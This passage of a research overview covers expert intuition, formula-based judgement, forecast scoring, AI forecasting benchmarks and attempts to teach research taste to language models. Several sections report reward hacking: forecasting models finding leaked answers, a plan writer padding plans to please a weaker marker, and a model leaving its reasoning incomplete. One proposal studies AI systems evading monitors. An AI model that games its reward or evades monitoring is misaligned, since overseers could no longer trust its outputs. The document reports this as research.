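The filters also used AlphaZero's judgement as the standard. A concept counted as teachable if it brought the student's moves closer to AlphaZero's, whether or not those moves were good. That is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's results support its judgement. But the same method applied to KataGo might extract its tendency to overrate large rings of stones. That mistake could pass both filters, since another network could learn it and human games may contain nothing like it, and experts would then learn it along with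 the program's sound ideas.

The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas doesn't show that they could have spotted a bad one, because they studied only lines that AlphaZero preferred. To test them as supervisors, researchers would have to mix in losing lines that look just as deep and see which lines the grandmasters reject.

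## Forecasts and strategic decisions judged whole or in parts

A chess player learns the result of a game within hours and can play thousands of games under the same rules. A minister who sets a thirty-year energy policy gets one result, decades later, after much else in the world has changed. Both may feel sure of the right choice. Psychologists have studied when such feelings deserve trust and whether people judge better when they split a question into parts. AI developers have trained forecasting systems on outcomes alone, which works well when there are plenty of outcomes.

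### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was usually right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because an intuition without skill behind it can feel just as convincing.

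Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a training course. As with chick sexing, the cues could be taught even though the experts hadn't been able to name them.

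Weather forecasters get similar practice, since they predict temperature and rain every day and soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are less accurate at predicting hail.

Short-range politics is harder, but people can learn to predict it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study of "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. Looking 300 days ahead, they could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

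Long-range strategy meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts from experts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because experts and newspaper readers could both have missed cues that existed. But even if such cues exist, experts have little chance to learn them when each answer takes decades to arrive.

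Partial feedback can be worse than none. An intelligence analyst may soon learn whether short-term predictions were right but rarely find out about long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein think this breeds overconfidence, because success with short-term predictions makes the analyst feel qualified to make long-term ones. Feedback can also be misleading. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A supervisor who compared his predictions with outcomes would have rated him highly.

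### Rating the parts and adding them up

Hiring is a convenient test of whether breaking a judgement into parts helps, because employers already collect separate scores for each applicant. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and academic admissions. Experts had judged each applicant as a whole from information such as test scores and interview ratings. A formula had combined the same kind of information, in some studies by just averaging the scores. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and later outcomes, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

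| What they predicted | Formula | Expert's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and had often seen more information than the formula used. The formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for fitting a formula to one sample, and the experts' figure in the last row comes from only 161 students. The measure of job performance was a supervisor's rating, which is itself a human judgement.

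The main reason for the gap seems to be inconsistency. An expert may give the interview a lot of weight for one applicant and very little for the next. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own judgements, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Each formula contained only the clinician's usual weights but applied them the same way every time.

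The result also appears outside hiring. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate in 63, experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 found no difference.

This sort of decomposition doesn't meet the third condition for being human-checkable, since an interviewer can rate every part correctly and still predict the whole poorly. It still predicts better than intuition does. So an incomplete set of steps can be worth having, but approving each step doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right.

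### A procedure for boards

A company deciding whether to buy a competitor rarely has a stock of similar cases from which to work out a formula. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed a substitute in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They argue that strategic options are like job candidates and that a board can evaluate them in much the same way. They called the procedure the mediating assessments protocol. The summary *Mediating Assessments Protocol* sets out roughly these steps:

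1. The board agrees in advance which aspects of the decision to assess. For a takeover, these might include the price, the quality of the managers and the fit between the two businesses.
2. Different analysts assess different aspects, comparing each with similar cases where they can.
3. The board discusses the assessments one at a time.
4. Only then does anyone form an overall view, and intuition is allowed at this point.

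Kahneman said in an interview reported by the NZ Herald that an essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition". That should help with the common problem of an early overall impression colouring everything people notice afterwards.

But the last step returns to overall judgement, which did badly in hiring. It may be worth keeping, because a one-off decision may depend on something nobody listed. Still, Kuncel and colleagues point out that a formula doesn't need past data. Experts can choose the weights, and the predictions hold up well even if the weights are somewhat wrong, as long as none points in the wrong direction. A board could therefore also average its ratings, and ask for a specific reason whenever its overall view disagreed with the average.

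### A structured technique that didn't help

Intelligence agencies have gone further than most companies in requiring structured methods. After the failures associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

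A colleague can check this decomposition one cell of the grid at a time, but the technique adds up only the negative ratings, which is a problem. Suppose hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The technique ranks B above A, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly favour A.

In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also knew 12 facts about the person, such as languages spoken, and how common each fact was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just trained in the technique and used it. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on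 average, compared with 21 for the analysts who worked however they liked. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

The technique did make analysts much better at recognising which facts were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of .68 with the facts' real usefulness, compared with .17 in the other group. This didn't make their answers any better. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same analysts used the information and found that those using the technique were less likely to take account of the tribes' shares of the population.

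Those shares were very useful. Anyone who ignored the 12 facts and answered 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% would have been off by only 9.5 points. Even someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points.

Simple arithmetic helped far more than the technique did. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the technique and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to total 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and averaging across all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. A later experiment, with people playing the part of analysts, also found that the technique made judgements less coherent and no more accurate.

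Judging a forecast or decision in parts, even crudely, seems to beat intuition when the parts carry some information, a sound rule combines them the same way every time, and the expert has had little useful feedback. A bad rule can waste good judgements of the parts. A crude formula is also unlikely to beat experts who have learned to spot strong cues through years of quick feedback, as good Go players have.

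### Scoring one forecast

A forecast doesn't have to come with steps, because anyone can score it once the answer is known. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing. If it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the score is 0.7² = 0.49.

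If the chance really is 70%, the forecaster can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would give 0.01 when the bill passes but 0.81 when it fails, for an expected score of 0.25. Always saying 50% also gives 0.25. More generally, when the true chance is q,

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. The score therefore gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge, which makes it a better training signal than most. But a single result is still a very noisy signal, because the forecaster who exaggerated to 90% gets the better score seven times out of ten.

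### Training on resolved questions

Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known. Developers can train a language model on resolved questions by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely:

1. The developer collects resolved questions, such as whether a bill passed by a certain date.
2. A model whose training data end before that date reads older news articles, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
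3. A program scores the probability against the outcome, for example with the Brier score.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to better scores more likely, without anyone judging the reasoning itself.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus and others, reports that training models on resolved questions improved their forecasts. Foresight-32B, a fairly small model, reached a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.211 for an untuned model about seven times its size. The British company Mantic used reinforcement learning to raise an open OpenAI model from 38.6 to 45.8 on one of Metaculus's scores (higher is better), level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

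Both tests used questions about past events, so the answers can leak. A search tool may return an article with the wrong date, or the model may already know what happened. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models given this instruction still showed a 52% gap in Brier score. If such leaks occur during training, the model earns its reward by finding the answer instead of forecasting it, which is reward hacking.

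When forecasts are judged against human opinion instead of outcomes, a better score doesn't always mean greater accuracy. Metaculus revised a model's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's human community, which were a reasonable proxy for the truth. The new instructions produced a closer match than the old ones, but they scored lower on about 350 live questions, with 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71.

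### AI against the best human forecasters

The answers to live questions can't leak, because nobody knows them yet. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places. But AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

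The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from data such as share prices. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked superforecasters above every model. Nine months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

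Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, but they hardly affect the Metaculus result, where people and AI systems forecast the same live questions in the same season. On short-range questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people.

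Training on resolved questions explains only part of this. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the underlying model mattered most, followed by the software that searches for news and averages several forecasts.

### How many questions it takes

Close contests like these need a lot of questions. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and their true average Brier scores differ by 0.01. On any one question, the difference between their scores varies widely, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. Averaged over n questions, it has a standard error of 0.15/√n. To stand out from luck at the usual 95% level, a difference of 0.01 must equal at least 1.96 standard errors:

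n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even with 860 questions, the test would miss a true difference of 0.01 about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,770 questions. Both figures assume the questions are independent, and ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

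A difference of 0.01 matters. By the formula for the expected score, a forecaster loses that much by being ten percentage points off on every question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the whole gap between Metaculus's professionals and someone who always says 50% at 0.13. Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect, only about 35 for a gap of 0.05 by the same calculation. Outcomes can therefore reveal a bad forecaster much faster than they can show which of two good ones is better.

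Published comparisons often fall short of this. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test of one AI system against market prices on 64 live questions, which its developers admitted were too few. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the margin of error would be about 0.04 either way. ForecastBench also has limited data on human forecasters. *The copier line* (2026), a critique of its scoring, notes that the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much toward their overall score as their 521 data questions.

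### Decisions that come once

A company that buys one competitor a year would need 860 years to reach 860 acquisitions, and both the company and its decision-makers would have changed by then. The outcomes of many strategic decisions also take too long to be used in training even once. Forecasting systems have an advantage over people here because developers can give them old data and rerun the same questions with different instructions. But this works only for kinds of questions with many known past outcomes.

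Decisions are also hard to judge because people see only what followed the option they chose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will do worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This is rarely possible with real strategic decisions, but skill at forecasting Freeciv may not carry over to forecasting what happens in real governments.

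When outcomes take years to arrive, developers most commonly test a system on short-range questions instead. They can check its forecasts of thousands of events over the next few months and hope that the skill carries over to the next thirty years. This at least rules out systems that can't forecast anything. But the inference can fail badly, as it did for the analyst whose short-term success led to overconfidence, and some subjects may need different methods. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works poorly when the trend itself is changing. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics, and AI solved one. One miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Astral Codex Ten reports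 that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

Developers can also check whether related forecasts agree, without waiting for any outcome. The chance that a disease disappears by 2040 can't be lower than the chance that it disappears by 2035. If B is some other event, the forecasts should also satisfy

P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B)

Suppose a system forecasts a 20% chance of war, a 60% chance of recession if there is a war, and a 25% chance of recession if there isn't. Its overall forecast for a recession should then be 32%. If it says 50%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, but this consistency check can't show which.

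Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A system that assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question will pass many of these checks but be useless. In the experiment with British analysts, making each person's probabilities consistent improved accuracy, but giving more weight to the more consistent analysts did not. Consistency is therefore more useful for correcting forecasts than for choosing forecasters, and a system rewarded only for consistency could learn to produce consistent forecasts without becoming more accurate.

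Ought wanted people to supervise the reasoning behind answers to long-range questions, and forecasting systems do write out reasons that people can read. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one such system about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Nobody could score the answer yet, but a doctor could have checked the medical claims behind it the same day.

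People can find mistakes by reading a system's reasoning. In a tournament in autumn 2025, two thirds of the winning developers reviewed their systems' work by hand, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Several found that a system had confused its units or dates. One system had lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

A reviewer has much more trouble checking how the system weighed the evidence. If a system starts from a historical rate of 20% and raises it to 35% because a new treatment looks promising, the reviewer can check the 20% and the facts about the treatment. Whether they justify 35% is another tacit judgement, like AlphaZero's estimate of a chess position. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence depends more on how coherent a story is than on the quality of the evidence, so several weak reasons that repeat one another can be very convincing.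 The written reasons may also differ from the ones that produced the number.

Researchers could measure how serious these problems are by showing reviewers pairs of forecasts on short-range questions that have since resolved, hiding the outcomes, and asking which forecast is better reasoned. With enough pairs, they could use Brier scores to check whether reviewers tend to prefer the more accurate forecasts. If reviewers' preferences don't track accuracy on three-month questions, there is little reason to rely on them for thirty-year questions.

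## Research taste learned from citations and from expert preferences

Research taste is the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing. It involves forecasting how an idea will turn out, and often that forecast can't be checked. An idea that nobody tries produces no result, and one that fails may have failed because of poor execution. Developers who want to teach taste to an AI system therefore need a substitute for known outcomes. Some have used citations, which reflect how other scientists received a paper after publication. Others have asked experienced researchers which proposals they prefer before anyone carries them out.

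### Predicting which paper gets cited more

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, formed 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. Each pair matched two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. Without this matching, a model could do well just by picking older papers or papers from crowded fields.

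The model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model attempts each pair several times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. As with the forecasting systems, nobody scores the reasoning itself. In one example, the model had to choose between an algorithm for training language models and a method for generating practice instructions for them. It correctly chose the algorithm, partly because algorithms stay useful longer than data preparation methods. That reason is sensible, but a bad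 one would have earned the same reward.

The table shows how often the version with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was right before and after training.

| Which paper has | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
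| More online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, presumably a far larger model, scored 81.6% on the papers up to 2024. Some of what the model learned carried over between fields, since a version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics, though by less.

Each model saw every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and its answer counted as correct only if it chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, presumably because its choice depended heavily on which paper came first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer consistently rather than from better taste.

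### Popularity and value

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive. The model has learned to judge impact by that definition, but whether it has learned to recognise good research depends on how closely citation counts correlate with quality.

The result on review scores is the best evidence that they are related, because conference reviewers read the whole paper and the model had never trained on their scores. But the model also got better at predicting online attention, which is a weaker measure of quality. A model that had learned only what excites scientists would improve on both.

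One simple explanation is that the model recognises work from famous groups. To test this, the team compared papers linked to the same academic and published in the same quarter and subfield, and separately compared papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so fame and broad topic can't fully explain the improvement. These controls don't show whether the winning paper was better or just more appealing to people who work on that topic.

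A whole field can also be wrong. A model trained on the citations of nineteenth-century physicists would presumably have learned to favour work on the aether. More data from the same physicists would have helped it predict their citations without making it better at physics. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations also undervalue papers that become influential late.

### Proposing ideas for the model to judge

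In the second stage, Tong and colleagues used the citation model to train another model to propose ideas. The second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. A small version of the citation model, with 4 billion parameters, compares every idea with every other:

reward = ideas beaten / (ideas in the group − 1)

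An idea that beats three of its four rivals earns 0.75. The rewards in a group always average 0.5, so they show which of the model's ideas the judge prefers but not whether the ideas are improving.

To measure that, the team compared ideas from before and after training. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of the comparisons, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from after the training period. But three other language models chose the winners by majority vote, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that such judges need to be checked against people. Language models also give less weight to novelty than expert reviewers do when reviewing papers.

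Citations appear to have contributed less than the headline figure implies. When the team repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data, the resulting model still won 73.0% of its comparisons with the original, and 70.5% on the later papers. So most of the improvement over 50% came from learning to produce what a language model prefers, and citations added about 8 to 12 points.

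The two stages also use different kinds of abstracts. The citation model learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually report what the researchers found. The abstract of a new idea can only promise results, and it can do so before anyone has done the research. A model that gives high scores to impressive findings may well give high scores to impressive promises too. Carrying out a sample of the ideas would show whether this happened.

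### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers directly which proposals for AI safety research they preferred. Their benchmark, built at Anthropic, tests whether a model can identify the preferred proposals. One proposal would test whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors if it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

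Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then judged them:

1. Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for a question. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
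2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.

The team measured how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of these judgements weren't reliable, which a tacit judgement is supposed to be even if nobody can explain it. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, because a researcher seldom learns how a rejected project would have turned out.

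Among judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after they discussed and revised their judgements. The revised judgements marked this way made up only about a fifth of the total. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49% after discussion, so there was no overall improvement. Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the gain didn't come simply from pooling two opinions.

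The team also used a language model to classify 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion, a kind of disagreement that experiments can't settle.

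For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew a separate outside score for each proposal and compared the two. The proposal with the higher outside score matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time.

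### How well models matched the researchers

The best of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched them on 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score about 5 points above or below 50%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result alone is weak evidence of taste.

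Other results make it more likely that Fable 5 has some real skill. It scored 48% when reasoning briefly and 60% when reasoning at length. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see those questions. But it scored 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

The models seem to have done badly on those 18 pairs because they favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though they, like the human researchers, had been told to judge the idea itself. A classifier found that 42% of the models' written justifications for these pairs relied mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities,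 by as much as 25 points on average.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models to compare the proposals separately on importance, novelty and ease of completion. The models' judgements of novelty agreed fairly well with the researchers' preferences, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but were almost unrelated to the models' overall choices. Those choices followed their judgements of importance, which hardly matched the researchers' preferences. The models could apparently judge a quality the researchers valued but gave it almost no weight. A simple formula might therefore do better than an overall judgement, as with job applicants. It would need testing on new pairs, because almost any formula can look good on the 92 pairs used to tune it.

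The human figure is uncertain too. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and four proposals appeared ten times each. On the 52 pairs left after removing those proposals, estimated human agreement falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. A gap probably remains, but the benchmark is too small to determine its size.

A perfect score would mean only that a model agrees with these researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers were right.

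### Rubrics split the verdict and not the work

Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' marking instructions and 60% with them. Opus 4.8 improved from 40% to 55%, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points and Kimi K3 gained 1. The instructions included a rubric with separate scores for the research question and the approach, and a description of what each overall score should mean.

A rubric is a partial decomposition. Its criteria are known, and a person can usually judge each one, but a proposal can satisfy them all and still be a bad idea. A rubric also splits up the evaluation of the finished plan, not the process of producing it. In mathematics, a labeller checks each line of the argument that produced the answer. Someone marking a research plan checks features of the finished document, such as whether it includes a fair comparison, but doesn't check the thinking that led to the plan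 or the research that would follow. Training on a rubric is therefore still outcome supervision, with more detailed marking criteria.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used such mark schemes at Meta to train a model to write research plans:

1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts the research goal and ten requirements for a good plan.
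2. The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the same model marks the plan. It has the list of requirements and a reference solution, which makes marking easier than writing.
4. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort.

The reward is the share of requirements met, with a penalty for plans that are too long. The penalty was necessary because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to mention each requirement, and language models also tend to rate longer answers higher.

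Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the plans that the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated, and the experts considered the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. They also judged 84% of the extracted requirements used for grading to be necessary for a good plan.

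The weaker marker's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping up. Later plans included more superfluous detail, which the weaker marker may have wrongly rewarded. This reward hacking occurred even though the marker had a specific list to check. The team used the version from step 100. That solution depends on having a stronger marker for comparison, and Goel and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced models won't have one.

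### Requirements that give away the answer

Some requirements are too easy to meet because they repeat the research goal. One of Goel and colleagues' goals asks for a "fully automated" way to improve the documentation of software tools, and the first requirement is that the method be fully automated. Checking that a plan follows instructions is reasonable, but a model can meet such a requirement by copying a phrase from the goal.

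Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in earlier collections of research questions and mark schemes could be inferred from the question alone. They reduced this to 3.7% in their own collection by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. Training on the new collection raised the average score of three small models by about 5 points across five benchmarks. Language models did the scoring, so these gains still need to be checked against expert judgment.

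Criteria that repeat the question reward copying, but stricter criteria taken from the answer can penalise a good alternative, because they reflect what one team of scientists happened to do. Suppose the original paper solved its problem with a new training method, and a model proposes using better data instead. The plan might be just as good or better, but it could fail every criterion about the training method. A research plan as original as Move 37 would probably score badly. General criteria, which Wang, Lu and colleagues give 30% of the weight, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

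### Ideas rated again after someone tried them

The experts who preferred Goel and colleagues' trained model also expected its plans to lead to better results in 73.4% of comparisons. There is good reason to doubt such predictions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

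Other reviewers had already scored written proposals for the same ideas. The table gives both sets of average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

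The AI ideas were rated better than the human ideas on every measure beforehand and worse on every measure afterwards. The final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' ratings dropped by a statistically significantly larger amount on all four measures. The original reviewers had systematically overrated the AI ideas, which makes this task hard to supervise.

The early scores also did little to identify the better ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With about 20 ideas in each group, a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily produce these values, and noisy ratings would lower them further. The study therefore suggests that expert judgement is a weak guide to any one project, but it doesn't show that such judgement is worthless.

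The written reviews help explain the drop. When judging proposals, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable measures of success. Six of the AI ideas included a study with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited by the planned human study. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

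These results are a problem for foresight approval, because an overseer who shared these reviewers' opinions would have rewarded the AI system for ideas that turned out to be mediocre. The system came from an older generation of models, and prompting methods are a narrow subject, so the gap may differ for current models or other subjects. The scores after execution were also human opinions, though based on actual results.

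In December 2025, Baig and colleagues chose the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round for safety research projects. They didn't tell the selectors that a model had written the proposals, and nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74.

### Predicting which idea will work

If experts can't reliably tell which ideas will work, a model may be able to learn to predict this from past results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that earlier papers had tested against each other. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to read descriptions of both methods, without their results, and predict which had done better on more benchmarks. With a tool for finding related papers, the trained model chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Leading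 models without this training did no better than chance.

On 45 harder pairs, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while a majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The system also got 21 right (63.6%) on 33 comparisons based on the unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' project. This is the fairest test, since the system can't have read about the results, but with only 33 comparisons the score could still be luck.

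A model could do well just by spotting the newer method, because a paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with. Wen and colleagues tested for this by separating the cases where the newer method won from those where it lost, and found similar accuracy in both. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, with little effect. The system did somewhat worse when the simpler idea had won, so it may still be mildly biased toward complex ideas.

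Training the model to write reasons before predicting made its predictions much worse. Wen and colleagues' model reached 77.0% accuracy when trained on outcomes alone, but only about 48% when trained to write reasons first. The reasons used for training came from the original model, filtered to keep only those that led to correct answers. But the original model was close to guessing, so many of those reasons were probably bad ones that led to the correct answer by chance.

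Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used better examples of reasoning and found a smaller drop in accuracy when the model wrote out its reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. It was right 77.1% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 71.35% when it also wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%. When they first rewarded correct verdicts without giving examples of good reasoning, the model hacked the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. They solved this by first training it to imitate reasoning from GPT-5 and from published papers.

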